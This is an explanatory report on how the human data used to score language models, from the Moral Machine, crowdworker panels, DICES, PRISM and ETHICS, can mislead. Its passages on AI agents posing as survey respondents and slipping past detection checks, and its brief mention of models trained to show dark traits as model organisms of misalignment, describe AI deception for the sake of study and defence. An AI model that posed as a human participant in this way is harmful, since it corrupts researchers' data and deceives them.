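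The survey's designers replied in *Big data, big problems* (2021) that no single number can sum up a survey's quality. For comparing places, they put its effective sample size at thousands or tens of thousands of responses a week. This defence works if the error is about the same everywhere, because the ranking of places then does not change. The defence held only some of the time, since the rank correlation between the survey's ordering of the states and the official one was 0.31 in March 2021 and 0.78 in May.

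Careful design helps but does not guarantee a good result. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) compares two surveys in India. The larger one had about 25,000 responses a week and an effective sample size of 2. The smaller, more carefully designed one had about 2,700 and an effective sample size of 9.

### Who visited the Moral Machine

In each dilemma on the Moral Machine website, a driverless car's brakes have failed, and visitors choose whether it should stay on course or swerve. The dilemmas vary nine factors, including the number of people at risk and their age, sex, fitness and social status. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

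For each of the nine, the researchers calculate an average marginal component effect. This is the difference in the probability of being spared between characters with one attribute and characters with the other, averaged over everything else in the dilemmas. The effect of age was 0.49, so roughly 75 in 100 decisions between young and old favoured the young. Visitors also strongly preferred to spare humans over pets and more lives over fewer.

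The team put the site online in June 2016 and hoped it would go viral. After 13 dilemmas, visitors saw a summary comparing their choices with everyone else's average, and could share it on social media. People who share such a summary mostly reach friends who resemble them, so sharing probably reinforced any skew among the first visitors. The site was in English at first and later in nine more languages, but not Hindi, Bengali or Swahili.

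The team has demographic information on only about 586,000 visitors, a quarter of the total, because the survey that collected it was optional. Most of these visitors had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties, and only 27 percent were women. Sample sizes ranged from 101 to 448,125 people across the 130 countries that the researchers analysed separately.

To check how much the skew mattered, Awad and colleagues compared visitors by age, sex, education, income, politics and religion. They found that none of the nine preferences changed direction in any group, and that every difference between groups was below 0.1. For example, men were 0.06 less inclined than women to spare women. The paper doesn't make the unit clear, but even if this means six percentage points, raising the share of women among visitors from 27 percent to half would move the overall result by only about 1.4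 points.

"The Moral Machine Experiment" reweighted its American visitors to match official figures on age, sex, income and education. The direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for the weak preference between pedestrians and passengers. The more a country differed from the United States in the World Values Survey, the more its visitors' choices differed from those of Americans (correlation 0.49).

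These checks are good evidence that age, sex and education did not produce the main results. They can't show whether a 25-year-old graduate who plays a game about driverless cars thinks like one who has never heard of it. The correlation with the World Values Survey supports comparisons between countries more than it supports any one country's figure. If visitors everywhere were unusually keen to spare the young, the ranking of countries could be right even though every country's figure was too high. Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the data as settling what societies want.

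### What the game let people say

A visitor who thought a car should ignore people's sex and age had no option to say so. Bigman and Gray (2020) tested how much this mattered in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*. They recruited about 3,000 people through Prolific to match the American and British populations on age, sex and ethnicity, but still had too few older people. They fairly call the samples "quasi-representative", since Prolific's members are also volunteers. After they excluded people who failed attention checks, 2,352 remained.

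They randomly assigned 1,129 of these people to a forced version with two options, for example killing men to save women or the reverse. The other 1,223 had a third option, to treat the two groups equally. In the forced version, 87.7 percent chose to save women. With the third option, 97.9 percent chose to treat men and women equally, and about 80 percent chose to treat children and elderly people equally. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

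The forced version reproduced the Moral Machine's preferences in a sample with slightly more women than men and hundreds of people over 58. The preferences matched more closely in direction than in strength. Awad and colleagues describe the Moral Machine's preference for saving women as weak, whereas the figure in the forced version was 87.7 percent. This is probably because Bigman and Gray varied one feature at a time. Someone who leans only slightly towards saving women will do so every time if sex is the only difference, but may decide by legality or numbers when those vary too.

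Bigman and Gray ran two more studies with American crowdworkers. In one, the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose that option in questions about sex (92.6 percent), fitness (88.8 percent) and social status (84.7 percent), but 53.1 percent wanted to spare people who obeyed the law over those who broke it. In the other, when asked which car to allow on the road, 89.9 percent preferred one that ignored personal features to one that considered them.

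### The Moral Machine team's reply

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad and colleagues accepted that the method affects the answer and that nobody could explicitly state a preference for equality. But they pointed out that the game did not force anyone to care about age. Every dilemma involved at least two features, so a visitor could have ignored age and decided by something else. If millions had done so, the effect of age would have vanished. Instead, it was one of the largest effects.

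They also objected to the wording. In Bigman and Gray's main study, the first two options mentioned killing, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. The third could just as accurately have read "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". In the second study, which used less flattering wording, support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower on half of the questions. Some of that drop may be due to the second study's different participants.

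Their most important evidence was unpublished data from the Moral Machine itself. After the 13 dilemmas, visitors who agreed to help explain their decisions saw nine sliders, one for each preference. The age slider, for example, had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and its midpoint meant that age should not count. The team had data from 585,531 people who moved at least one slider.

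The slider answers confirmed four strong preferences from the game: for humans over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, and pedestrians crossing legally over those breaking the law. For four weak preferences, including those for women and for fit people, visitors most often chose equal treatment on the slider. The game and slider answers clearly differed only on social status. Visitors tended to save people of higher status in the game, but most often chose equal treatment on the slider.

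Each slider started at an estimate of the visitor's preference, based on the choices they had just made. This may have pulled answers towards the game's results. The researchers repeated the analysis with only those who had moved the slider in question and found the same pattern. But these people were still Moral Machine visitors who had just answered 13 dilemmas about whom to kill.

The two teams agree more than the exchange suggests. Both found that when people could choose equality, it was the most common answer for sex, fitness and social status. They still disagree about age, and neither result can resolve that because the teams asked different people in different ways.

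When people chose between saving men and saving women, the question format affected the results far more than the shortage of women in the sample. Correcting that shortage would change the Moral Machine's result by a point or two. In Bigman and Gray's experiment, adding a third option cut the share who would save women from 87.7 percent to no more than 2.1 percent. This comparison comes from two rich English-speaking countries, and the shortage could matter more elsewhere.

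### Scoring models against forced choices

*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) turned the game into a test for 19 models, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and several versions of Meta's Llama. The test has 460 short dilemmas, machine-translated into 107 languages and each presented in both orders, for a total of 98,440 prompts.

Many models declined to choose between lives. GPT-3 refused 12.1 percent of the time, and newer models refused much more often, especially when choosing between men and women. The researchers therefore started the model's answer themselves, saying in effect that the car "should save", and let the model finish the sentence. Most models then chose one side.

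The researchers measured six preferences. Each is a share between 0 and 1, such as how often the model saves the young. The misalignment score is the Euclidean distance between the model's six shares and those of the Moral Machine's visitors:

√(Σ(*p*<sub>model</sub> − *p*<sub>human</sub>)²)

The overall score runs from 0 to √6 (about 2.45). Only three models, all versions of Llama 3 or 3.1, scored below 0.6, equivalent to a gap of about 0.245 on each preference. The researchers concluded that most of the models did not match human preferences well. GPT-4o Mini did worst, mainly because it nearly always chose the same side. Across models, the overall score correlated most strongly with the preference on sex (0.87), followed by age (0.69) and fitness (0.68).

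An impartial model and one that shows extreme favouritism can get the same score on this measure. About 75 percent of visitors' decisions favoured the young. A model that always saved the young would be about 25 percentage points from that figure, and so would a model that ignored age and split its choices evenly.

If equal treatment counted as an answer, some verdicts about which model is closer to people's views would reverse. A model that always saves women would be 12.3 points off Bigman and Gray's forced answers (100 − 87.7). A model that treats the sexes equally, and so picks each half the time when forced, would be 37.7 points off (87.7 − 50). If people and models could both choose equal treatment, the second model would always do so and only 2.1 percent of people would disagree with it. At least 97.9 percent would disagree with the first, which would still always save women.

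The same reasoning does not apply to all six preferences:

| Preference in Jin and colleagues' test | Bigman and Gray, equality allowed | Moral Machine sliders | A model that treats both sides equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Equality | Equality | Agrees with most people |
| Fitness | Equality | Equality | Agrees with most people |
| Social status | Equality | Equality | Agrees with most people |
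| Age | Equality | Save the young | Depends on the source |
| Number of lives | Save more | Save more | Disagrees |
| Humans or pets | Not asked | Save humans | Disagrees |

Jin and colleagues also altered four open models to make them refuse less, and found that the models' answers moved closer to people's. If the options had included treating both groups equally, the same change might well have moved the answers further from people's, at least when the choice was between men and women. A refusal is weak evidence that a model believes in equality, since developers train models to avoid talk of killing in general. Testing for that belief would require offering the models the third option.

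The study supports the conclusion that most of these models, when forced to choose, weighed lives differently from visitors to the Moral Machine. Like Durmus and colleagues, the researchers do not claim that models should match the human data.

### The same data in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the 2016–2017 decisions to score newer models. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) compared 75 model configurations with the visitors' nine average effects. Larger models were closer to the human averages. A tenfold increase in size reduced the distance by about 21 percent, so at that rate halving the distance takes a thousandfold increase.

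Takemoto treats this as progress in moral judgment. But visitors tended to save executives over homeless people, so a model that ignored social status would score worse on that dimension than one that shared the visitors' bias. The sliders suggest that many of those visitors would have preferred the model that ignored status. Takemoto acknowledges that the data come mostly from Western countries and that the distance measures agreement with these participants rather than with a universal moral standard.

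The data are safer to use for comparing countries. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (Ng and Kasneci, 2026) collected 57,600 forced choices from four models about whom a robot should help first, and tested whether they varied between the United States, China, Japan and Mexico in the same order as the visitors' choices. For example, visitors from the United States score 0.68 on saving more people over fewer and those from Japan score 0, where 0 is the weakest preference of any country and 1 the strongest. The models' choices mostly did not follow these differences, and the match was worse in Chinese and Japanese.

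Comparing only the order of countries requires weaker assumptions about the sample, but it still assumes that the Japanese who found the site differ from other Japanese in the same way as Mexican visitors differ from other Mexicans. Four countries also give only six pairs to compare on each question, so one misplaced country affects half of them.

*SimBench* (2025), a test of how well models can simulate human answers, avoids the problem in another way, by prompting the model to answer as a user of the Moral Machine website. It compares the model's answers with those of 492,921 visitors to the site. This tests whether the model can predict the website's users, so they don't need to represent anyone else.

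Some newer studies have changed the answer options or had trouble getting models to answer. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), an experiment on how an AI teammate affects group discussion of a driverless-car dilemma, added an option to treat all lives equally in response to criticism of forced choices. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), which compared specially trained models with the Moral Machine's averages, reports that the models often refused to engage with the dilemmas in early tests.

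### Student samples and the WEIRD critique

Psychologists relied on convenience samples long before the web. *The Weirdest People in the World?* (2010), by Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan, introduced the term WEIRD for people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. It cited a survey of leading psychology journals in which 96 percent of research subjects came from countries with 12 percent of the world's population. Many were American undergraduates. On tasks ranging from visual illusions to sharing money with strangers, results varied widely across populations, and WEIRD people were often outliers. Henrich later helped write the Moral Machine paper, whose team wanted data from as many countries as possible.

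Convenience samples can still give the right answer to some questions. In 2018 Alexander Coppock, Thomas Leeper and Kevin Mullinix compared 27 survey experiments on nationally representative samples with repeats on convenience samples, and found that the effects were usually similar. A survey experiment measures how much a change in the question or its context alters people's answers. If the change affects nearly everyone in the same way, it matters little who takes part. Bigman and Gray's main finding is an experimental effect, since they assigned people at random to the two formats. But the average answer within either format could still depend on who took part.

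### Test norms from pooled convenience samples

A norm for a psychological test is the mean score of a reference group, which researchers use to decide whether someone's score is high. The Short Dark Triad has 27 statements that measure Machiavellianism (a manipulative attitude), narcissism and psychopathy on a scale from 1 to 5. In *Evaluating Psychological Safety of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) gave this test to five models from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and concluded that all of them had a "relatively darker personality pattern" than people.

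The human norm is a simple average of the mean scores from ten earlier studies, with 7,863 participants in total. Psychologists ran those studies for their own purposes and did not set out to represent a population. The test's developers, for instance, used students and crowdworkers. Pooling the studies makes the norm look solid, but it doesn't make the participants more representative. The simple average also gives a small study as much weight as a large one.

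| Trait | People, mean (SD) | GPT-4 | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 2.96 (0.65) | 3.19 | +0.35 |
| Narcissism | 2.97 (0.61) | 3.37 | +0.66 |
| Psychopathy | 2.09 (0.63) | 1.85 | −0.38 |

GPT-4 therefore scored lower on psychopathy than the average person, which contradicts the summary's statement that all models scored higher. If the standard deviations describe the spread among individuals and the scores are roughly normal, GPT-4 scored higher on Machiavellianism than about 64 percent of people, which would be unremarkable. But Li and colleagues' description suggests that the standard deviations measure the spread among the ten studies' averages. In that case, the human samples differed from each other by more than GPT-4 differed from their mean. The evidence that a model scored higher than humans is stronger for the older GPT-3, whose psychopathy score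 of 2.93 was 0.84 points above the human mean.

Other researchers reached different conclusions about the same traits. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) used the same pooled norm of 7,863 people and found that GPT-4 scored below the human average. *On the Psychology of GPT-4* (2024) puts GPT-4's Machiavellianism score at 1.65 to 2.00, depending on how much randomness was allowed in its answers, while Li and colleagues report 3.19. The difference between the two studies is at least five times the 0.23 gap on which the "darker" verdict for that trait is based. *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023) tested other models and found that most scored below the human norm for Machiavellianism but above it for narcissism.

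The choice of reference group can also change whether a model's score looks unusual. *Do GPT Language Models Suffer From Split Personality Disorder?* (2024) reports that GPT-3 scored above the general human average on the HEXACO, another personality test, but that its scores were closer to those of a norm group of college students.

A study can avoid relying on human norms by comparing a model with itself. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) trained models to show dark traits and measured the change from each model's score before that training. All four kinds of dark model scored significantly higher on the Short Dark Triad. That result would hold even if the published human averages were badly wrong, but it would not show whether the original models were darker than people.

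## Check that crowdworkers' answers are careful and their own

Crowdworkers choose their tasks, so self-selection affects them as it affects visitors to the Moral Machine. They also have a financial incentive to rush, because a hasty answer usually pays as much as a careful one. Since late 2022, they have been able to use a chatbot to write the answer in seconds.

### How researchers recruit and screen crowdworkers

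A researcher posts a task with a fixed payment and conditions for taking part, and eligible workers decide whether to take it. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) paid Americans on Prolific and MTurk $1.25 for a five-minute survey about drones and privacy. They admitted only workers whose approval rate, the share of their past work that researchers had accepted, was above 98 percent. Participants on both platforms were mostly white, and those on MTurk were younger.

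A crowdworker's high approval rate is weaker evidence of good work than it seems, because researchers often accept bad work. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed answers written by AI, but only 17 of the 44 had rejected them.

Researchers use attention checks, which are questions with an obvious right answer, such as one with the instruction to select "disagree". For labelling tasks, they also tell workers what counts as harmful or offensive, so the labels partly reflect the researchers' own definition.

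Most labelling tasks use only three to five raters per conversation. Suppose 40 percent of a population would call a chatbot's reply unsafe. A majority of three randomly chosen raters will call it unsafe 35 percent of the time, so three different raters could easily have produced the opposite label.

### Who the raters are in DICES and PRISM

Developers use DICES to test whether a model's safety judgments match people's. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected ratings of conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. In one part, 173 people in the United States and India rated 990 conversations, and each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings. In the other, 123 Americans each rated the same 350 conversations on 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar faults. If a person answered "yes" to any question, their overall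 rating of the conversation was "unsafe".

The researchers removed 19 of the 123 Americans for poor work, such as suspiciously fast ratings or the same label for every conversation. Of the remaining 104, 49 belonged to Generation Z, the youngest of three age groups, and 25 were white. The team wanted enough people in each group to compare them, so an unweighted average describes this pool, not the American public. The dataset contains 36,400 overall ratings but only 104 for each conversation, so even with a random sample, the margin of error for one conversation could be almost 10 percentage points.

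In-house safety experts also rated the 350 conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority on 34 percent of them. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" on 30 percent of the conversations, and the reverse happened on 4 percent. A model that always agreed with the experts would therefore match the crowd's majority on only 66 percent. A developer could report that model as well aligned or as far too cautious, depending on whose labels the developer used.

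Raters' backgrounds also matter, some more than others. Aroyo and colleagues cite research in which African American and LGBTQ raters judged toxicity differently from other people. In DICES, white raters were the most likely to choose the same answer as each other and multiracial raters the least likely, but Latino raters agreed most on another measure. DICES had only 13 multiracial and 22 Latino raters, so one or two careless people could noticeably change either group's result.

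PRISM records which chatbot replies people prefer. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, who held 8,011 conversations with language models and scored 68,371 replies. Each crowdworker also answered a survey about their background and described in a few sentences how an AI system should behave. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of how to adapt models to individual users, still uses these data.

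All 1,500 participants came from Prolific. They include samples of 300 people each from the United Kingdom and the United States, matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Like Bigman and Gray's samples, these are only "quasi-representative". The other 900 participants average about a dozen for each of the 75 countries in the dataset, which is too few to describe most of them.

After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, each participant continued with the model they had rated highest and scored two more of its replies at each turn. The later scores therefore compare replies from a model the participant already preferred, and give little information about how they would have judged the other models.

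### Careless and false answers

Some people sign up for online surveys to get the reward and make no effort to answer truthfully. Pollsters call them bogus respondents, and many of them answer "yes" to any question. Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues estimated in *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (2020) that they make up 4 to 7 percent of people in opt-in polls, which anyone can join.

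The damage can be much greater within a subgroup. In December 2023, an opt-in poll reported that 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew Research Center asked its randomly recruited panel the same question, 3 percent of that age group agreed (Keeter 2024, *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*). In the opt-in poll, 48 percent of young adults wanted abortion to be always illegal or legal only in special circumstances, compared with 23 percent in Pew's.

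If bogus respondents alone explain the difference on abortion, they must have made up at least about a third of the poll's "young adults". This minimum assumes that they all gave the restrictive answer, so that their share *b* satisfies 0.48 = 0.23(1 − *b*) + *b*, which gives *b* ≈ 0.32. Other differences between the samples may explain some of the gap, but an earlier opt-in survey by Pew also suggests that many answers were false. In that survey, 12 percent of respondents under 30 and 24 percent of those who said they were Hispanic claimed a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, while the true figure for Americans rounds to zero.

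Insincere respondents often claim to be young or Hispanic, perhaps because researchers are keen to recruit these groups, but being young or Hispanic does not make people careless. Surveys also often ask whether someone is Hispanic as a yes-or-no question, so people who always say "yes" are counted as Hispanic.

False answers like these can make a model's views look much further from people's than they are. A model that never agrees that the Holocaust is a myth would differ from young Americans by 20 points in the opt-in poll, but by only 3 points in Pew's panel. A claim that a model fails to reflect a minority's views therefore needs particular care if the data come from an opt-in sample and the view is rare.

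Pew has since tested ways of removing bogus respondents. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports on 11,114 American adults who took an opt-in survey in November 2024. One method used trap questions about things almost nobody has done. Ten percent of respondents said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6 percent said they used a social network that Pew had made up. A second method used an automated service to test people before the survey began, and a third kept only people whose name and address matched a voter database.

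| Screening method | Respondents removed | Said "yes" to at least 10 of 15 questions | Gave a nonsensical, irrelevant or probably AI-written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7% | 12% |
| Trap questions | 18% | 1% | 7% |
| Automated prescreening | 48% | 2% | 5% |
| Matching to voter database | 64% | 12% | About the same as with no screening |

Voter matching made the data worse because it removed many honest people who did not want to give their name and address. Trap questions did nearly as well as prescreening while removing far fewer people.

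Cleaner data did not always give a more accurate result. Before screening, the survey had Donald Trump and Kamala Harris tied, with Trump 2 points below his true share. Screening with trap questions changed the result to a 3-point lead for Harris, and prescreening changed it to a 6-point lead. Harris supporters were overrepresented among the genuine respondents, and the bogus respondents had partly offset that error because most of them said they had voted for Trump. A sample that matches one known figure may therefore still contain many false answers.

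Mercer also notes that checks for very fast or repetitive answers miss most bogus respondents. The DICES team relied largely on such checks. But rating all 350 of its conversations took almost 12 hours at the median pace of two minutes each, so someone looking for quick rewards would probably choose another task.

Pew's respondents came from a marketplace that pools people from many suppliers, so its figures do not apply directly to Prolific, which runs its own panel. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms for *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026). Panels that recruit their own members gave better data than marketplaces on nearly every measure. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific funded the study and employs two of its authors, so the ranking deserves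 some caution. Pew has no such stake, and its finding that nearly a fifth of a marketplace sample failed trap questions is consistent with the ranking.

### Answers written by AI

Prolific and MTurk both forbid workers to use AI tools, according to WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide*. Many workers use them anyway. In *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), Rilla, Werner and colleagues distinguish people who get help with part of a task, such as wording or translation, from those who hand the whole study to an AI agent, a program that reads and fills in web pages by itself. They add that people may also answer differently because they suspect other participants are AI.

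In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin tried to measure chatbot use among crowdworkers. Their survey recorded what 250 participants copied, pasted and typed. They flagged anyone who admitted using AI, pasted at least once per open-ended question, or both copied a passage of the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere. In the standard five-minute survey, they flagged 8 percent of 50 Prolific participants and 83.7 percent of 49 MTurk participants.

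With groups this small, the exact figures are uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 19 percent for Prolific and from about 70 to 93 percent for MTurk. The MTurk interval is too narrow, because 40.8 percent of the participants there had closely related internet addresses, and some may have been the same person or a coordinated group. In two more Prolific surveys, one longer and one with a request not to use AI, 1 of 50 and 0 of 50 participants were flagged. The share across all three Prolific surveys was 3.3 percent. The gap between the platforms is far too large to be due to chance, but 83.7 percent is a poor estimate for MTurk as a whole.

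The researchers also had no way to confirm who had used AI. Pasting is an unreliable sign of it, because people can paste in answers they wrote themselves in a separate editor, or retype a chatbot's answer. On MTurk, some people may have said they used AI only because they were clicking at random.

A larger study found a similar rate on Prolific. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports keystroke data from 928 participants between May and July 2025, about 9 percent of whom submitted text they could not have typed themselves, despite measures to deter this. The rate probably depends on the task. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts reported AI use at close to a third in text-heavy crowd work.

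Researchers disagree more about AI agents. Gordon and colleagues detected them in 11 to 16 percent of MTurk responses and in 1 percent or less on every other platform. The flagged MTurk responses were poor, which suggests old-fashioned scripts more than language models. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that AI agents could pass as survey respondents, told Retraction Watch that outsiders could not verify the result because Prolific had not given them its detection tool. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Chen, Urminsky and colleagues, 2026) found that 6 to 41 percent of participants failed its tests for AI, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4 percent of people tested in person. But careless people online may fail more often than people who answer in front of a researcher, so the higher figures probably include many humans.

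Low rates from early 2026 may not last. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) had nine agents complete the same survey and compared them with 3,242 people on Prolific. Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check reliably caught them all, and several agents cost very little to run.

### How AI-written answers change the measured gap

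Suppose a share *h* of people would choose some answer, the model being tested chooses it with probability *m*, and a share *c* of the "human" answers actually comes from that model or one like it. The dataset will then record (1 − *c*)*h* + *cm* instead of *h*. The measured gap is

*m* − [(1 − *c*)*h* + *cm*] = (1 − *c*)(*m* − *h*)

so the true gap shrinks by the factor 1 − *c*.

| Source of the estimate | Share written by AI | A true gap of 30 points appears as |
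|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin, all three Prolific surveys | 3.3% | 29.0 |
| Xu and Malkin, standard survey on Prolific | 8% | 27.6 |
| Reported use in text-heavy crowd work | About 33% | About 20 |
| Xu and Malkin, standard survey on MTurk | 83.7% | 4.9 |

The Wasserstein distance shrinks by the same factor, and the squared difference of means shrinks by the square of that factor. At 8 percent, a squared difference of 0.09 would appear as 0.076.

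When crowdworkers submit AI-written answers, models look more aligned than they are. If a study finds a large gap between the model's answers and the crowdworkers' despite this, the true gap is probably larger. A small gap is much weaker evidence of alignment, because the study may partly be comparing the model with AI output. Careless answers can make the gap look larger or smaller.

The calculation assumes that the AI-written answers resemble those of the model being tested. If workers use a different model, the comparison can favour the model they used. Suppose 40 percent of people choose an answer, while model A chooses it 60 percent of the time and model B 25 percent. B is closer to people, at 15 points away compared with 20 for A. If A wrote a third of the "human" answers, the recorded human share would rise to about 47 percent. A would then appear closer, at 13 points away compared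 with 22 for B.

The shares in the table come from written answers, but most comparisons with models use multiple-choice answers or ratings. Xu and Malkin do not know whether the people they flagged also used AI for the multiple-choice questions. Only 67.4 percent of those people passed a reading check that current chatbots pass easily, compared with 90.9 percent of the others, so many of them probably answered the multiple-choice questions themselves without reading carefully. For such questions *c* may be well below 83.7 percent, but the answers would still be poor evidence of what people think.

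### Safeguards with evidence behind them

The strongest evidence concerns the choice of platform. Xu and Malkin, Gordon and colleagues, and several earlier studies all found serious problems on MTurk. Even so, 47 of the 100 experienced researchers surveyed by Velutharambath and colleagues had used it. The researchers surveyed most often ran crowdsourcing studies to evaluate the output of models.

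Recording keystrokes and pasted text works reasonably well against people who copy from a chatbot. It is less reliable against AI agents, some of which enter text without pasting. Rilla and Nussberger's team found that written answers separated agents from people better than timing or ratings did, so a labelling task with at least one open question is easier to check than one where workers only click buttons. Pew showed that trap questions about impossible experiences help catch bogus respondents.

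Asking people not to use AI is easy, but the evidence that it works is weak. The share of participants flagged on Prolific fell from 8 percent to zero, which could easily be chance in groups of 50. In an earlier experiment that Rilla and colleagues cite, up to 24 percent of crowdworkers used AI after researchers asked them not to. Blocking copy and paste can backfire. When Xu and Malkin tried it on MTurk, 29.4 percent of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

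Fast completion is a poor sign of AI use. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI-written answers, 28 counted unusually fast completion as a signal. But the people Xu and Malkin flagged took a median of about ten minutes, compared with about six for the others. That difference was not statistically significant, but it doesn't suggest that AI users finish faster.

A study should therefore name its platform, give the dates of data collection and report how many people it excluded and why. It should also show whether the gap changes when those people are included. Six of the 44 researchers said they had kept AI-written answers without treating them differently, and readers of their papers may be unable to tell.

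Chatbots cannot have supplied the Moral Machine's decisions from 2016 and 2017 or the answers in Bigman and Gray's experiments from 2020, because ChatGPT was not released until November 2022. DICES came out in June 2023, but its paper does not say when the ratings were collected. PRISM followed in April 2024, and its participants' written descriptions of how AI should behave are more vulnerable to chatbot use than their scores. Older data can still contain careless answers. The Pew respondents who claimed to have submarine licences did so in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT's release.

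## Check how moral judgment datasets settled on a right answer

Even careful people who write their own answers disagree about whether an action is wrong. But a dataset used to score models by accuracy needs one label for each item, so researchers have to turn several opinions into one. They decide who writes the scenarios, how many people judge each one, how much agreement is enough, and what to do with items that fall short. These decisions affect both the highest score a model could reach and what a high score means.

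### How ETHICS got its labels

The ETHICS dataset has more than 130,000 examples. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) divides them into five parts: commonsense morality, justice, deontology (duties and rules), virtue ethics (character traits) and utilitarianism (well-being).

MTurk crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test wrote most of the scenarios. For the short examples of commonsense morality, each worker wrote one scenario in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which the narrator does not, so the first opinion on the right answer was the writer's own. In the utilitarianism part, workers ranked scenarios by how pleasant they would be for a typical person from the United States. Those rankings reflect what the workers think Americans enjoy, which may differ from what the workers themselves enjoy.

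Other people then judged each example, and the researchers discarded those without enough agreement:

| Part of ETHICS | Judges per item | Rule for keeping the item |
|---|---|---|
| Short commonsense scenarios, justice, deontology | 5 crowdworkers | At least 4 agreed |
| Virtue ethics | 3 crowdworkers | All 3 agreed |
| Utilitarianism | 7 crowdworkers per pair of scenarios | A majority agreed with every ranking in the set |
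| Long commonsense scenarios | Reddit users, with at least 100 votes | At least 95% of votes gave the same verdict |

The long scenarios come from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. For each comment with a clear verdict, the researchers added its upvotes to the total for that verdict. Anyone who upvotes a comment has already read someone else's opinion, so 100 upvotes contain less information than 100 independent judgments.

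Hendrycks and colleagues wanted clear-cut cases for ETHICS. "I broke into a building" counts as wrong, although a firefighter might have a good reason to do it. They avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment, and removed highly political posts. They made a separate, unlabeled set of about 1,000 posts on which Reddit users were split, with 40 to 60 percent on each side. Neither this set nor the labeled one includes posts on which 60 to 95 percent of votes agreed, and many everyday moral disagreements probably fall in that range.

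The dataset also has a "Hard Test" set. To build it, the researchers trained two small models on most of the data, tested them on the rest, and selected the items on which they did worst. This removes items that a model can solve from superficial cues. But a wrong label also makes an item hard, so the Hard Test set probably has a higher share of wrong labels than the dataset as a whole. The paper describes an extra round of consensus checks only for the normal test set.

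To see whether culture affected the labels, the researchers had ten MTurk workers in India judge each short commonsense scenario in the test set. The majority verdict matched the official label for 93.9 percent of the scenarios, and the researchers suspect unfamiliar idioms caused many of the mismatches. The result is reassuring for these scenarios, but the five-judge check had already removed many of those most likely to divide people.

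### The noise ceiling

Suppose 72 percent of people think an action is wrong, and a dataset labels it by the majority vote of three randomly chosen judges. All three will call it wrong 0.72³ ≈ 37 percent of the time, and exactly two will do so 3 × 0.72² × 0.28 ≈ 44 percent of the time, so the label will match the majority view 81 percent of the time. This rises to 86 percent with five judges and 90 percent with seven.

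A model that always gave the majority view would score about 81 percent on a dataset of such items with three judges each, or about 86 percent with five. It would miss the rest because some items happened to get unusual judges. Its score is the noise ceiling, the best any model could do given the error and disagreement in the human data. A model could beat the ceiling only by luck or by learning the labels themselves, for example from a copy in its training data.

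Discarding disputed items raises the highest possible agreement with the dataset's labels. The table compares a simple majority vote with a rule like the one in ETHICS, which keeps an item only if at least four of five judges agree.

| People who hold the majority view | Ceiling, majority of 3 | Ceiling, majority of 5 | Items kept if 4 of 5 must agree | Ceiling on the kept items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
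| 50% (even split) | 50% | 50% | 38% | 50% |
| 72% | 81% | 86% | 59% | 96% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% | 92% | Over 99% |

For items on which people divide 72 to 28, the stricter rule raises the ceiling from 86 to 96 percent by discarding about four in ten of them. On each item kept, 28 percent of the population would still reject the majority view. An item on which people are evenly split passes the test more than a third of the time, so agreement among four of five judges is weak evidence that a case is clear-cut. Evenly split items are probably uncommon in ETHICS, because the researchers asked for clear cases.

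Scoring rules can further reduce the score that a model with perfect judgment would get. In the justice and deontology parts of ETHICS, a model gets credit only if it classifies every example in a group correctly, usually four examples. If 5 percent of labels were wrong, independently of each other, a model with perfect judgment would get credit for only about 81 percent of groups of four (0.95⁴).

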